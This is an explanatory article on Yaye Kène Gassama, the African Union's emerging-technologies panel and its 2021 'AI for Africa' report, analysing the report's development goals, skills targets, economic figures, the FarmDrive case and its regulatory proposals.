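# Yaye Kène Gassama and the African Union's AI for Africa Report

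## Yaye Kène Gassama and the African Union's technology panel

Yaye Kène Gassama is a Senegalese plant biotechnologist and former minister who chairs the African Union High-Level Panel on Emerging Technologies (APET), a group of about ten experts that advises African governments on new technology. The panel's main work on artificial intelligence is AUDA-NEPAD's *AI for Africa: Artificial Intelligence for Africa's Socio-Economic Development*, a ten-chapter report published in August 2021. It is separate from Smart Africa's "Artificial Intelligence for Africa Blueprint", also published in 2021.

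The African Union (AU) includes all 55 countries of the continent and replaced the Organisation of African Unity in 2002. Its heads of state and government make the most important decisions in an Assembly, and its secretariat, the African Union Commission, works from Addis Ababa. The African Union Development Agency (AUDA-NEPAD) runs the AU's development programmes from Midrand, near Johannesburg, and published the 2021 report. Older documents call it NEPAD or the NEPAD Agency, after the New Partnership for Africa's Development, the programme it grew out of.

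APET judges a technology largely by what it could do for the goals of two AU plans, Agenda 2063 and STISA-2024. Agenda 2063 is the AU's fifty-year development plan, which AU leaders sum up as "The Africa We Want". STISA-2024, the AU's science, technology and innovation strategy for 2014 to 2024, has six priorities: hunger, disease, communication, protection of the environment and space, living together as a society, and wealth creation. Even APET's response to COVID-19 followed these six headings.

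### From plant biotechnology to technology policy

Gassama's own research is in plant biotechnology rather than computing. She teaches at Université Cheikh Anta Diop in Dakar, and the fullest account of her research is SenePlus' *CELLE QUI FAIT POUSSER LE RIZ EN MILIEU SALE*, a French-language profile and interview from September 2015. Her laboratory used androgenesis, a technique for raising whole plants from male reproductive cells, to produce rice that tolerates salty soil. The rice was intended for the Casamance region of southern Senegal, where growing rice matters socially as well as economically to some ethnic groups. She also cloned varieties of cowpea, put new genes into the hibiscus that Senegalese call bissap, and propagated trees such as acacia and cashew. She told SenePlus that research should lead to products or services that people can use.

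In the same interview, she argued that twenty years of consuming genetically modified crops had produced no scientifically proven case of harm, but she still wanted precautions against the plants spreading into the environment. APET later took much the same position on other technologies, supporting their adoption with rules.

The university's staff directory, UCAD's *Yaye Kène GASSAMA*, lists her as a professor from October 2004 and at the higher rank of *professeur titulaire* from March 2016. She was Minister of Scientific Research in 2005, according to ICRISAT's *Prof Yaye Kene Gassama*, a short biography from an international crop research institute, and the first woman to hold the post, according to a 2018 conference agenda from FNIH, the American Foundation for the National Institutes of Health. As minister she chaired the African Ministerial Council on Science and Technology, according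 to ISAAA AfriCenter's *Prof. Yaye Kene Gassama*, and she has run Senegal's national agency for applied scientific research. She is vice-president of the country's academy of science and technology and has worked with the Forum for African Women Educationalists to get more girls into science and mathematics.

Gassama's work on biosafety, the control of risks from modified organisms, may be the most relevant item on this list to her later role as chair of APET, though it is less prominent than others. For three years she coordinated Senegal's part in a United Nations biosafety project, which ended in a regulatory framework that the parties agreed on. She then helped design a programme to align biosafety policies across West and Central Africa. APET has likewise recommended common rules across borders for one technology after another.

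### How the panel works

The idea for a panel came from the AU's ministerial committee on education, science and technology. According to the African Academy of Sciences' *Harnessing Innovation and Emerging Technologies to Address the Impact of COVID-19*, the committee asked the Commission and the development agency for advice on "technology prospecting", including the regulation and ethics that new technologies would need. The ministers also wanted a standing way to get expert help. Heads of state took this up in 2016, but the AU's own accounts disagree on the month. NEPAD's *African Union Commission appoints High Level African Panel on Emerging Technologies* (2016) gives January, while AUDA-NEPAD (2020) refers to a decision at the July summit.

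On 18 December 2016 NEPAD announced that Nkosazana Dlamini Zuma, then Chairperson of the Commission, had appointed ten experts to the panel. Calestous Juma, a scholar of innovation at Harvard, co-chaired it with Gassama, who is listed in the announcement as Yaye Kène-Gassama Dia. Most of the others came from biology, public health or research management. Oye Ibidapo-Obe, a Nigerian professor of systems engineering, was the closest to a computing specialist, and none of the ten biographies in the announcement mentions AI.

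Juma, Gassama's co-chair, had died by the time NEPAD published the panel's first reports, and by 2018 she was the only chair. She still held the post in February 2025, when AUDA-NEPAD's *Regulation and Responsible Adoption of AI for Africa* appeared. She therefore seems to have been sole chair for all of the panel's published work on AI.

The panel used a survey to pick ten technologies to study, which AUDA-NEPAD lists on its page about APET: gene drives, microgrids, drones for farming, next-generation medicine, AI, urban agriculture, synthetic biology, 3D printing, next-generation batteries and water purification. It took gene drives, drones and microgrids first. NEPAD's *APET endorse executive programme on innovation, emerging technologies* reports that the panel decided to study AI, blockchain and batteries at its fourth meeting, in Cairo. Blockchain was not among the ten, so the panel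 evidently does not treat its list as binding.

A joint secretariat, with staff from AUDA-NEPAD and the Commission, helps the members produce the reports. It does research and writing, collects text from outside specialists and keeps the work on schedule. Other experts comment on the drafts, and the panel then meets to approve them, sometimes with conditions. In April 2022 it endorsed a policy document on genome editing provided that the drafters incorporated the comments it had received, according to AUDA-NEPAD's *African Union High Level Panel on Emerging Technologies Appoints Two New Members* (2022). The conclusions and recommendations formally belong to the panel, however much the secretariat writes.

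A finished report goes to the Chairperson of the Commission, who passes it through the AU's subsidiary bodies to the summit of heads of state. Heads of state endorsed the recommendations of the first three reports in January 2018, and the reports were launched in Kigali that June. A single government can also ask the panel for advice, but only on a matter that affects regional cooperation. The panel uses the Calestous Juma Executive Dialogue, a series of meetings and training sessions for senior civil servants, to reach the officials who would have to act on its reports. About 240 delegates attended the third one, held online in 2020.

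NEPAD's *Drones on the Horizon*, one of the first three reports, is a good example of the advice this process produces. Drones can photograph a field under cloud cover and deliver the images almost at once, which satellites cannot do, so a farmer can apply water or fertiliser only where the crop needs it. The panel called the technology a potential game-changer but acknowledged obstacles. A small commercial drone flew for 24 to 40 minutes on a charge, growers could not use the images until someone had interpreted them, and drones made much more economic sense on large single-crop farms than on the small mixed plots common in Africa. Some governments had also made drones hard to import or fly. The panel asked each country for rules that weighed public security against innovation and jobs for the young, and asked the AU for a continental framework so that the rules would match across borders.

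This preference for writing rules while a technology is still being introduced dates from the start. In the 2016 announcement, NEPAD promised "responsible regulation" that would not place an undue burden on adoption. In the 2021 report, AUDA-NEPAD paid tribute to Diran Makinde, a staff member who had worked on both the drone and AI reports, as a firm believer that science and technology "can co-evolve with regulations".

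The panel also favours African expertise and production, and events during the pandemic supported its case. At a meeting in 2020, one member complained that governments were importing test kits through closed borders while teams in Ghana, Senegal, Kenya and Uganda were developing their own. That meeting led to a white paper on COVID-19, with recommendations for the immediate response, the recovery and longer-term reform. Three years later, the secretariat made the same argument about vaccines. In *Blogging for Impact*, Ambali, Dugbazah and colleagues (2023) wrote that Africa imports almost 99% of the vaccines it uses, and repeated the panel's advice to build factories and harmonise the regulators who inspect them. The panel also draws on people based outside Africa. The drone report had a contributor from Oxford, and two of the panel's members work at universities in Canada and the United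 States.

### What Gassama has said about AI

Gassama has said very little about AI on the record. The one substantial quotation comes from the panel's sixth meeting, held online in the spring of 2020. "If there's a word to remember during this pandemic, it is resilience," she told the members, as reported in AUDA-NEPAD's *African Union High Level Panel on Emerging Technologies addresses innovations*. She then named AI and 3D printing, both of which the panel was studying, and said their use against the virus pointed to the importance of harnessing such technologies as societies changed how they work, learn, communicate and look after their health. The quoted remarks, made as she opened the meeting, endorse AI in general terms and don't discuss its risks or how to regulate it.

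Her other public statements are about technology in general or about other technologies. In *African Union High Level Panel for Emerging Technologies*, a set of slides for the United Nations commission on science and technology, Gassama (2018) presented the panel's first three reports and left out AI. She credited African creativity in information technology with thousands of start-ups. She described drones, gene drives and microgrids as components of an integrated approach, none of them a cure on its own, and wanted governments, donors and companies to lead more actively.

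When Gassama opened the panel's April 2022 meeting, about eight months after the date on the AI report, she told members that the panel's work needed more publicity to reach the people it was meant for. She expected science and new technology to improve African lives through cleaner water, better health and economic growth. SenePlus' *YAYE KENE GASSAMA, FEMME DE SCIENCE*, the notice for an undated video interview in French, mentions AI as one of several topics, along with girls' education, her studies in France and her encounter with Sufism, but does not quote her on AI.

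### Who wrote the 2021 report, and when

Quoting the 2021 report as Gassama's own words would be a mistake, because she was not on the nineteen-member team that researched and drafted it. AUDA-NEPAD credits the text to the panel, its secretariat, and "African experts and researchers on Artificial Intelligence". Six members of the team worked for AUDA-NEPAD. The thirteen outsiders included Deshen Moodley, a computer scientist at the University of Cape Town, and two scholars from the University of Pretoria: the philosopher Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem and the data scientist Vukosi Marivate, who is also active in the Deep Learning Indaba, a network and yearly gathering of African machine-learning researchers. The panel, which had no AI specialist when it started, therefore brought in people who knew the field, but they came disproportionately from South Africa, where seven of the thirteen were at universities.

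One of the drafters, William Wasswa, later joined the panel itself, in April 2022, when the AU filled two seats left empty by deaths. He leads a laboratory for medical imaging and AI at Mbarara University in Uganda.

The report also carries a disclaimer that its findings, interpretations and conclusions are "entirely those of the authors" and do not necessarily represent the view of AUDA-NEPAD or the AU's member states. International bodies often use such wording, but it is a little odd here because the agency's own staff made up almost a third of the drafting team. In practice, the disclaimer means that the 2021 report is advice to governments and does not commit them to anything.

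The report is dated August 2021, but much of the text is older. The investment figures are for 2018 and 2019, and the articles it cites on AI and the UN's development goals are from 2020. The secretariat had already announced the report for 2021 in AUDA-NEPAD's *Can Africa Accelerate A Post COVID-19 Socio-Economic Transformation* (2020), a blog post on AI and the recovery from the pandemic. The editing was light. The table of contents still has an entry for "Co-chairs", apparently left over from the earlier reports. The summary lists only Kenya as having begun work on a national AI strategy, while the introduction lists both Kenya and Tunisia.

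*Pioneering Africa's AI Future*, AUDA-NEPAD's announcement about the drafting of the AU's Continental AI Strategy, gives a later date, February 2023, for APET's release of a report on harnessing AI. This is probably the same document, because the citation line of the 2021 report also has "Harnessing Artificial Intelligence" in the title, and February 2023 may be when the AU formally launched it. If so, the text governments received in early 2023 had largely been written before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

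## The report's case for AI and its plan for skills, infrastructure and money

The 2021 AI for Africa Report bases its case for AI on goals that African governments had already adopted. Agenda 2063 has twenty of them, from a high standard of living to a cultural renaissance, and the panel looks for uses of AI that would advance each one. African countries benefit little from AI at present, which the panel attributes to shortages of trained people, reliable electricity, internet access, computing power, data and capital. Most of its recommendations aim to reduce one of these shortages.

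The first two of the report's ten chapters introduce the continent's problems and explain AI, the third collects African examples, and the fourth matches AI to the goals. Chapter 5 is mainly about policy, chapter 6 about obstacles and investment, chapter 7 about society and ethics, chapter 8 about research, and chapter 9 about youth and skills. Chapter 10 has the formal recommendations but leaves out most of the plan. Chapter 5 has the longest list of proposals, about twenty, and two of the three numerical targets for skills appear only in the executive summary.

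### Matching AI to the goals

In a six-page table, AUDA-NEPAD lists each Agenda 2063 goal with related United Nations development goals and examples of AI. The entry on the environment, one of the best, includes a system for finding leaks in water pipes, developed at Tshwane University of Technology in South Africa, simulations of how sand dunes form, and forecasting tools for solar and wind power in four countries.

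Other entries are much weaker. The same paragraph, about reducing corruption and staying ahead of cyber threats, appears beside five different goals. For the goal that Africa should finance its own development, the report lists devices that enhance human senses and a data platform for agricultural research, neither of which would raise money. Two goals, a united Africa and continental financial institutions, have no AI use beside them. In the French edition, AUDA-NEPAD's *L'IA pour l'Afrique*, the paragraph on corruption appears beside both.

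The printed English table also still contains an editor's complaint that "the number order on this table does not make sense". This oversight is harmless, but the table's blanks and repetitions undermine the claim that AI can serve the whole of Agenda 2063. The table makes a reasonable case for AI in farming, health, energy and environmental monitoring, but hardly any for its use in continental unity or public finance.

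The African examples in chapter 3 vary in the same way. At the Grootegeluk coal mine in South Africa, drones and image analysis produce survey data every twelve-hour shift, compared with twice a month for manual surveys. AI for Africa cites DataProphet, a South African company that sells quality-control software to manufacturers in Germany and the United States, as proof that Africa can export AI as well as import it. But it also concludes that AI can diagnose disease accurately from a Ugandan system that only keeps track of cancer patients, which a hospital can do without AI. The report credits StarShea, a Ghanaian scheme that connects women who farm shea nuts to the world market, with raising earnings by over 50% in six months, but it doesn't cite a source or explain what the AI did.

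### How much Africa could gain

The economic figures need the most caution. AUDA-NEPAD credits the consulting firm PwC with an estimate that AI could raise world GDP by 14% by 2030, which it gives as $115.7 trillion. The correct figure, from PwC's *Sizing the prize*, is $15.7 trillion, made up of $6.6 trillion from higher productivity and $9.1 trillion from extra consumption. Someone evidently typed an extra 1, and the mistake appears twice in the English edition and again in the French one. If $115.7 trillion were 14% of world GDP, the world economy would be worth more than $800 trillion, whereas PwC's figure implies about $112 trillion.

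The regional figure is correct but too broad to be very useful, because it combines Africa with Oceania and some Asian markets. PwC put their total gain at $1.2 trillion, or 5.6% of GDP, as the Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay also reported. From this, the AI for Africa Report concludes that Africa "can reap significant economic rewards", although it has no separate estimate for Africa. PwC expected almost 70% of the world's gain to go to China and North America. The World Economic Forum (2017), summarising the same study, described the gains for developing countries in Africa, Latin America and Asia as modest.

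The executive summary opens with a third projection, that AI could double the growth rate of African economies by 2035, but gives no source. The projection may come from a 2016 work on AI and growth by Purdy and Daugherty, which is in the bibliography, but the text doesn't connect the two.

A finance minister therefore shouldn't use any of these numbers to decide how much to spend. The extra digit makes the world market look seven times as large as PwC's estimate, and the growth claim is unsupported. Neither fault affects the argument that a particular system could help a particular clinic or farm, because that argument depends on evidence about the system.

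### What holds Africa back

The report is more convincing on obstacles, partly because it doesn't claim that AI can get around them. It estimates that more than 630 million Africans lack reliable electricity. Machine learning needs fast processors, which are expensive to buy and run, and renting computing power over the internet only helps people who have a good connection. Many systems also learn from labelled data, such as X-rays that a doctor has marked as healthy or diseased, and such data are scarce. The report warns that without investment in power and communications, the benefits of AI will go to "a few privileged elites".

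AUDA-NEPAD reports that more than half of the Africans who applied to present work one year at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, could not get visas to Canada, where it was held, and that this was the second year of such refusals. Much of the best-known AI work in Africa also depends on foreign companies such as Google, which has a laboratory in Ghana.

The AI for Africa Report gives contradictory figures on African research. It states that only five African countries have more than 1,500 publications on AI, then that one "of those countries" has 127 and all the rest have none. The error may come from misreading the accompanying map, which sorts countries into three categories. The counts are too unreliable to rank African countries or to show that most of them publish nothing. The general point that African research on AI is scarce and concentrated in a few places is probably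 right, and the case for training more researchers doesn't depend on the exact counts.

### The four-condition test and FarmDrive

Governments with so little to spare have to choose which kinds of AI to pursue, and chapter 4 offers a test for this. The drafters adapted it from the Emerging Technology Analysis Canvas, a framework that Srinath Perera published in 2018. A technology has to meet four conditions:

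- **Trigger:** there is a development need, and an AI innovation that addresses it. The drafters add that the innovation may change how people understand the need.
- **Impact:** the technology could make a significant difference.
- **Feasibility:** the available resources are clearly sufficient.
- **Risk:** the technology can get past the risks of developing and adopting it.

The report never applies the test to its own case studies. FarmDrive, its longest example from agriculture, is a good one to test. The company produces credit scores for smallholders (farmers with small plots) who have no banking history. Farmers register by text message and record their income and expenses on a phone. FarmDrive's algorithm combines these records with other data, including soil type, weather and phone usage, according to How We Made It In Africa's *How this Kenyan company saw an opportunity to link small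 scale farmers*. Capital FM's *Safaricom Spark Fund backs agricultural analytics startup* (2017) also lists satellite and economic data. A bank can use the score to decide whether to lend, and the farmer receives and repays the loan through mobile money.

AUDA-NEPAD reports that less than 1% of bank lending in Africa goes to agriculture, and banks have trouble judging farmers who keep few records. The law firm Sidley, in a description of a FarmDrive project, puts the share in Kenya at under 4% and adds that most existing mobile loans are too small and too short for people with irregular incomes. It also argues that farmers need insurance, savings and links to markets along with credit. A closer look therefore changes the problem, as the drafters said it might, because a better credit score is only part of what a farmer needs.

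The case study lists five ways FarmDrive could help farmers, such as reducing hunger and including more women in finance, but gives no figures on loans made, repayments or harvests to show its impact. The United Nations' *Rita Kimani*, a profile of one of the founders, puts the number of farmers at just over 3,000. WSA's *FarmDrive* (2016), an entry from an international awards scheme, describes the company as "unlocking access" to finance for over 50 million. The larger number is presumably the market FarmDrive hoped to reach.

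Feasibility depends on both farmers and banks. Farmers need only a basic phone, and FarmDrive tried its record-keeping app with 2,000 dairy farmers in Githunguri, Kenya, according to How We Made It In Africa's *FarmDrive*. The company was also developing a paper workbook that farmers could hand to an agent. Banks were more difficult, and one of the founders, Bosire (2015), acknowledges in the abstract of *FarmDrive, a win-win system* that they "remain to be won over". According to chapter 6 of the report, banks prefer simple formulas they can explain to complex models they can't.

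The case study doesn't discuss risks, though some are obvious. A drought can ruin a borrower with an excellent credit score, phone records are private, and a farmer whom the algorithm wrongly rejects may never learn why. On this evidence, FarmDrive clearly meets the first condition, may meet the third in some countries, and hasn't been shown to meet the other two. That would justify a trial that carefully measures repayments and harvests, but not yet a national programme.

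The report also wrongly lists FarmDrive among technologies developed in South Africa. The French edition repeats the error, although the report's bibliography cites the company's Kenyan website. AgFunderNews' *FarmDrive Raises Funding to Help Africa’s Smallholder Farmers Get Finance* describes it as a Kenyan start-up, founded in 2014 by Rita Kimani and Peris Bosire, who met at university in Nairobi. The error doesn't change how the scoring works, but it matters for the feasibility condition because FarmDrive pays out loans through M-PESA, the mobile-money service that Kenyans use. A government that wanted to copy FarmDrive would first have to check whether its farmers had a similar service.

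The test is a useful checklist, but it has no thresholds, and the report doesn't name anyone to apply it. It also leaves out whether a cheaper option without AI would do the job as well, a question I would expect any finance ministry to ask.

### Training people

The skills plan has three numerical targets. The rates in the table assume steady progress from 2021 and an even split among the AU's 55 member states.

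| Target | Deadline | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| 400 African PhDs in AI, data science and related fields | Five years | 80 a year, or about 1.5 per member state |
| An AI centre of excellence in every country | 2030 | About six new centres a year |
| 50 million young Africans with skills in AI, data science and similar technologies | 2063 | About 1.2 million a year, or 22,000 per member state |

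The target of 400 PhDs is small for a continent, but the deadline is tight. A doctorate usually takes at least three years, so most of the students would have had to start almost immediately. If they all stayed in Africa and spread out evenly, each country would have about seven, enough to staff a modest centre of excellence. But some would probably leave. AUDA-NEPAD says graduates go abroad because jobs and research money are lacking, and it proposes mentoring and career support to keep them. However, the target only covers the number of degrees, not how many graduates stay.

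The target of 50 million skilled people works out at 125,000 trainees for each of the 400 new PhDs, too many for them to teach. The report also does not define "skilled". Someone who labels images and someone who designs neural networks might both count, but training them would cost very different amounts.

The number is so large because about 60% of Africans are under 25. The AI for Africa Report argues that China's advantage in AI is its data and America's is its companies and talent, and that Africa's could be its young people, who would meet a growing world demand for AI skills. It calls for foreign companies to outsource AI work to Africa, much as they sent manufacturing to China and software development to India. Elsewhere it insists that young Africans should shape the technology and do more than support outside products. These aims can conflict, because outsourcing creates jobs at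 home but the foreign client usually decides what to build.

Schools would teach computing, including some AI, with basic coding from primary school onwards. Children would also learn to think about the effects of AI on society. The report suggests personalised teaching software to help with the shortage of qualified teachers, but the schools that most lack teachers may well lack electricity too. At university, computer science departments would update their courses quickly and offer basic AI to students of every subject. Master's programmes would grow into centres of excellence and send some of their students on to doctorates. People already in work would take short courses.

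The panel's most practical proposal is for governments to fund and expand organisations that already teach AI, such as Data Science Nigeria and the Deep Learning Indaba, and to connect them with universities. Young people in Nairobi were already meeting at weekends to teach each other, and students in Pretoria and Lagos had set up AI societies. Building on such groups would be faster than waiting for new institutions, since the teachers and students are already there. The panel also wants to bring NeurIPS and other major conferences to Africa, which would spare African researchers the visa problems they face when travelling to conferences elsewhere.

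The panel says women and girls should make up "substantial percentages" of every initiative but sets no target, so a government could claim success with almost any result. By the report's figures, women are under 30% of the world's researchers and under 22% of people in AI-related fields, and the gap is wider among researchers from French-speaking countries. Chapter 10 adds disabled people to the groups that training should reach, also without a target.

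### Computing, data and languages

Trained researchers also need computing power, so the panel proposes an African supercomputing project for research in medicine, genomics, agriculture and transport, along with investment in the specialised chips that speed up machine learning. The report gives no size, location or budget for the supercomputer. It notes that a small AI company can start cheaply because good development software, such as PyTorch and TensorFlow, is free. Each country would choose a standard set of these tools and base its training courses on them.

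Under the report's plan, each government would publish its data, as Ghana had begun to do through its Open Data Initiative, and the AU would combine the national collections under a common standard. Pooling makes sense for small countries, whose own records may be too few to train a reliable system. It would also take a lot of work because ministries record the same things in different ways, and some of the most useful data, such as medical records, are too sensitive to publish.

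The panel also wants support for language technology so that people can digitise African languages. The African Languages Technology Initiative, a Nigerian organisation, has already worked with Microsoft to put Windows and Office into Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba. For research more broadly, the panel favours applied work on farming, education, health and commerce, and wants scholars to move more freely between African countries and share equipment.

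### Who would pay

Chapter 10 has a section on allocating "specific resources" to AI, but it gives no amounts. The panel recommends that governments invest in research, give companies incentives and support small businesses. It recommends that private companies fund research, scholarships and school computer laboratories. The panel also wants an AU fund for start-ups in AI and related technologies, but does not propose a size or name any contributors.

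The AI for Africa Report could have used available figures for comparison. AUDA-NEPAD reports that Canada committed $125 million over five years to its AI strategy, and that the Lagos Plan of Action of 1980 asked African states to spend 1% of GDP on science and technology. Even a rough cost estimate would have helped. At a hypothetical $100 per person, training 50 million people would cost $5 billion, or about $120 million a year until 2063. That is nearly five times Canada's annual commitment, and it excludes the cost of supercomputers and PhDs.

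The report is almost as vague about who is responsible. National governments would lead, each writing an AI strategy with progress indicators, and the AU would handle common matters such as pooled data. The report calls this division of labour a federated strategy. A proposed African institute would coordinate the national efforts, and AUDA-NEPAD would monitor progress. But no body is responsible for producing the 400 PhDs or the 50 million trainees, and the panel can only advise.

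The report also leaves the order of spending unclear. Chapter 8 ends by saying that Africa "must first address the fundamentals", meaning internet access, electricity and the governance of information technology. If this is meant literally, many countries should build power lines before supercomputers, and much of the plan would have to wait. The report doesn't say how much could go ahead in the meantime, although free software, short courses and support for existing groups seem the obvious places to start.

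## The dangers the report sees and the rules it recommends

The panel ranks unemployment and inequality as the greatest dangers of AI in the short to medium term, for Africa and the rest of the world. It says doomsday scenarios, in which AI poses a "grave and imminent danger" to humankind, are fictional. Accordingly, most of its regulatory advice concerns problems that already existed in 2021, such as biased software, faked videos and leaked personal data. Very little of it would help a government deal with an AI system that escaped its developers' control.

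### Job losses

*AI for Africa* (2021) is inconsistent about unemployment. Chapter 2 puts it first among the dangers, but in the executive summary AUDA-NEPAD cites predictions of mass unemployment as an example of the "misperceptions" people have spread about AI. A later section of chapter 2, on myths, agrees with the summary. As evidence, it points to the factories that took in people who left farms in the nineteenth century and the jobs that computers created in the twentieth. It also predicts that AI will take over tasks rather than whole occupations. Software can search legal documents or screen X-rays, but lawyers still have to argue before judges and doctors still have to talk to patients.

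The history suggests that the number of jobs can recover, but not that the people who lose their jobs will get the new ones. Automating only some tasks can also eliminate jobs, because an employer whose software does half of the clerks' work may keep only half of the clerks. Chapter 7 lists clerks and bank tellers, jobs held mostly by women, as at high risk, and chapter 1 mentions predictions that millions of field workers could lose their jobs in the next few decades. Apart from retraining, the panel's main remedy is "consideration" of a universal basic income once AI has spread in Africa, but it doesn't estimate the cost.

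### AGI and existential risk

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), also called strong AI, means AI that could learn or carry out any intellectual task a human can. According to Chapter 2, AGI was speculative as of March 2020. The chapter lists several tests for it, including one in which a robot would enrol at a university, take the same classes as other students and earn a degree.

The section on existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity, is more balanced than the word "fictional" suggests. It covers the views of Elon Musk, Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who think the risk deserves far more attention. Researchers who share their concern want to solve the control problem, which is how to design an AI that keeps behaving well after it has improved itself beyond human intelligence. The section also covers critics, some of whom compare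 belief in superintelligence to religion. The computer scientist Andrew Ng likens the concern to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

As the drafters present it, the sceptics' case is mostly about timing. Gordon Moore, of Moore's law, doubted that a singularity would come soon but admitted that he didn't know why he felt that way. The computer scientist Gordon Bell expected humanity to destroy itself first. If AGI is thirty years away, the danger isn't imminent, but it could still be real. Perhaps the drafters only meant to deny that it was imminent.

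The AI for Africa report says that the singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI outstrips human intelligence and its effects can't be foreseen, "may be decades or centuries away". The only survey figures in the chapter are for AGI, and they suggest decades. In four polls from 2012 and 2013, the median expert gave AGI an even chance of arriving by a date between 2040 and 2050. The mean was 2081, presumably because some very late guesses pulled it up. A singularity could come long after AGI, so the polls don't rule out centuries, but the median dates fall well within the period of Agenda 2063.

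The report handles this evidence carelessly. It says that 16.5% of the experts answered "never" and that 90% were confident of success, which adds up to more than 100%. The second figure is probably a garbled version of a separate question about when the experts would be 90% confident. The report also describes technological change as exponential in chapter 2, but explains in chapter 8 why AI research has slowed down.

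The report's best argument is that governments need policies urgently because breakthroughs are notoriously hard to predict. This argument also undercuts the word "fictional" and the estimate of decades or centuries, because an unpredictable breakthrough could come early. A government that took "fictional" literally would see no reason to prepare for an early breakthrough.

### Five principles and a federated strategy

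Chapter 5 sets out five principles for African AI policy. According to the principle on developing and transferring science, AI theory is the same everywhere but each application depends on local conditions. A country that imports an AI system should therefore also acquire the science behind it, so that its own engineers can adapt the system. "African solutions to African problems" is the political version of this idea. The report notes that the European Commission based its approach to AI on European rights and values, and says Africa should base its approach on African ones.

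Under the diversity principle, Africa's variety is an asset. This principle is the basis for the federated strategy, which divides work between the AU and national governments. *AI for Africa* assigns AI in health to the AU but leaves it unclear who should handle most of its other regulatory proposals.

"Social management" means treating AI as a social process and managing its side effects. The AI for Africa Report accepts that AI carries the values of its makers, but also says that it is neither good nor bad until people use it. These claims don't fit together well, because facial recognition software that fails on black women, one of the examples in chapter 7, is faulty before anyone misuses it.

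The fifth principle, AI for the good of all, takes its requirements from a 2018 report by the British House of Lords. AI should serve the common good, be intelligible and fair, and respect privacy, and all citizens should have the education to live well alongside it. AI should also never have autonomous power to "hurt, destroy or deceive" people, which is the closest the panel comes to a rule for AGI. The panel accepts foreign ideas if Africans adapt them, but it hardly adapted this list.

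### From guidelines to binding rules

The panel recommends that governments start with soft regulation, meaning guidelines and principles without legal force, while they prepare formal law. It describes two models: five principles from the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, and 23 from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI. The panel wants Africa to write its own principles.

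Starting with guidelines makes sense for countries with few AI specialists. The OECD's *AI governance in Africa*, which draws on a March 2026 workshop with officials from 12 African countries, also advises against rushing into a comprehensive AI law. But it puts more weight than the panel does on enforcing the laws that most countries already have on data, consumer protection and cybersecurity. The panel only asks governments to examine how AI fits into existing law. The OECD's approach is better, because companies can ignore a guideline more easily than they can ignore a data protection authority.

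The report recommends separate regulations for politics, warfare and healthcare, on the grounds that AI has great power in these fields and can do great harm. The list omits policing, which chapter 2 describes as among the most controversial uses of AI. It also omits the courts and bank lending, although chapter 7 warns of discrimination in both.

For politics, the panel wants "highly restrictive" rules on deepfakes (realistic fake video or audio made with AI) and fake news, along with tools to detect them. There is a good case for restricting deepfakes, since a forged video of a candidate can swing votes before anyone disproves it. Restricting "fake news" is riskier because the report doesn't define the term, and a government could use such a law against its critics.

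The panel advises African countries to join "the ban" on offensive autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. No such treaty existed in 2021. The drafters cite United Nations meetings about these weapons and an open letter from researchers, so the advice was effectively to support a ban that others had proposed. The word "offensive" could also exempt weapons that a government describes as defensive. The AU was still not fully part of the discussion in 2026, when *Priorities for Africa*, from the American think tank the Stimson Center, recommended that it take part in the UN talks on lethal weapons.

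For health, the AU would create a continental framework that builds on the work of an expert group on AI run by two UN agencies and an international forum of medical device regulators. This is a good use of the federated strategy, because a small country could rely on shared rules instead of writing its own. The panel also wants general guidelines on data quality, privacy and security, which every government agency, business and university would adapt. The executive summary suggests the AU's existing convention on cybersecurity and personal data as a common basis.

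### Precision evaluation

The panel's most useful technical proposal is precision evaluation, which means testing an AI system separately on each demographic group, and each combination of groups, that it will serve. The drafters credit it to a 2020 paper by Darlington Akogo of minoHealth AI Labs, who was on the drafting team. A hypothetical trial of a diagnostic system on 1,000 patients shows why it matters:

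| Patients | Number | Correct diagnoses | Wrong diagnoses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 900 | 855 | 45 | 95% |
| Group B | 100 | 65 | 35 | 65% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 920 | 80 | 92% |

A patient in group B is seven times as likely to get a wrong diagnosis as one in group A, but a regulator who saw only the 92% overall accuracy might well approve the system. If a hospital elsewhere used the same system on 100 patients from group A and 900 from group B, overall accuracy would fall to 68%. An importing country can therefore learn very little from the overall figure unless its population resembles the one in the trial.

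Testing accuracy for every combination of sex, age and ethnic group would be expensive. Two sexes, four age bands and ten ethnic groups make 80 combinations, so a trial with 100 patients in each would need 8,000 people with known diagnoses. Smaller samples would be cheaper but much less reliable. At 65% accuracy, the margin of error is about nine percentage points with 100 patients and about 30 points with ten patients. The AI for Africa Report acknowledges elsewhere that African medical data are scarce, but it gives no minimum sample or minimum accuracy. A regulator could start with a few large groups and refuse approval if accuracy in any of them fell below a fixed standard.

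### Bias, courts and African values

Chapter 7 explains where such failures come from. A system that learns from past decisions can learn the prejudice in them, and it may discriminate by proxy. A lender's software, for example, might have no data on an applicant's ethnicity but use a home address that reveals it. The report warns that people could lose access to home loans this way, and that speech software may fail to recognise women's voices. It recommends an agreement between industry and government on transparency and fairness, which is weaker than a legal duty to run the tests described in chapter 5.

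The AI for Africa Report objects that the female voices of digital assistants such as Alexa and Siri present women as suited to secondary roles, and that their accents are foreign to Africa. It calls for more African women to design AI systems and bring local knowledge to them. In South Africa, women are 28% of AI professors, compared with a world average of 20%. This encouraging figure is the only one the report found for Africa on women teaching AI.

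The chapter is least helpful on liability. It asks who should be liable for harm (the manufacturer, the programmer, the user or the software itself) and whether an autopilot needs a different rule from a robot vacuum cleaner. These are reasonable questions, but a judge hearing an injury claim needs at least a provisional answer. The chapter could have proposed, for instance, that whoever puts a system into use pays first and then recovers the money from the manufacturer if the product was defective.

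The drafters give clearer advice on the courts. AI can fabricate evidence, and some legal systems use it to make predictions about bail. The drafters say any such use must respect human rights, avoid discrimination and rest on good data, and the court must be able to explain it. In Chapter 2, they are more optimistic about predictive policing, which they think could reduce human bias if governments deploy it well. Chapter 7 explains that this is difficult because police records may contain the same bias.

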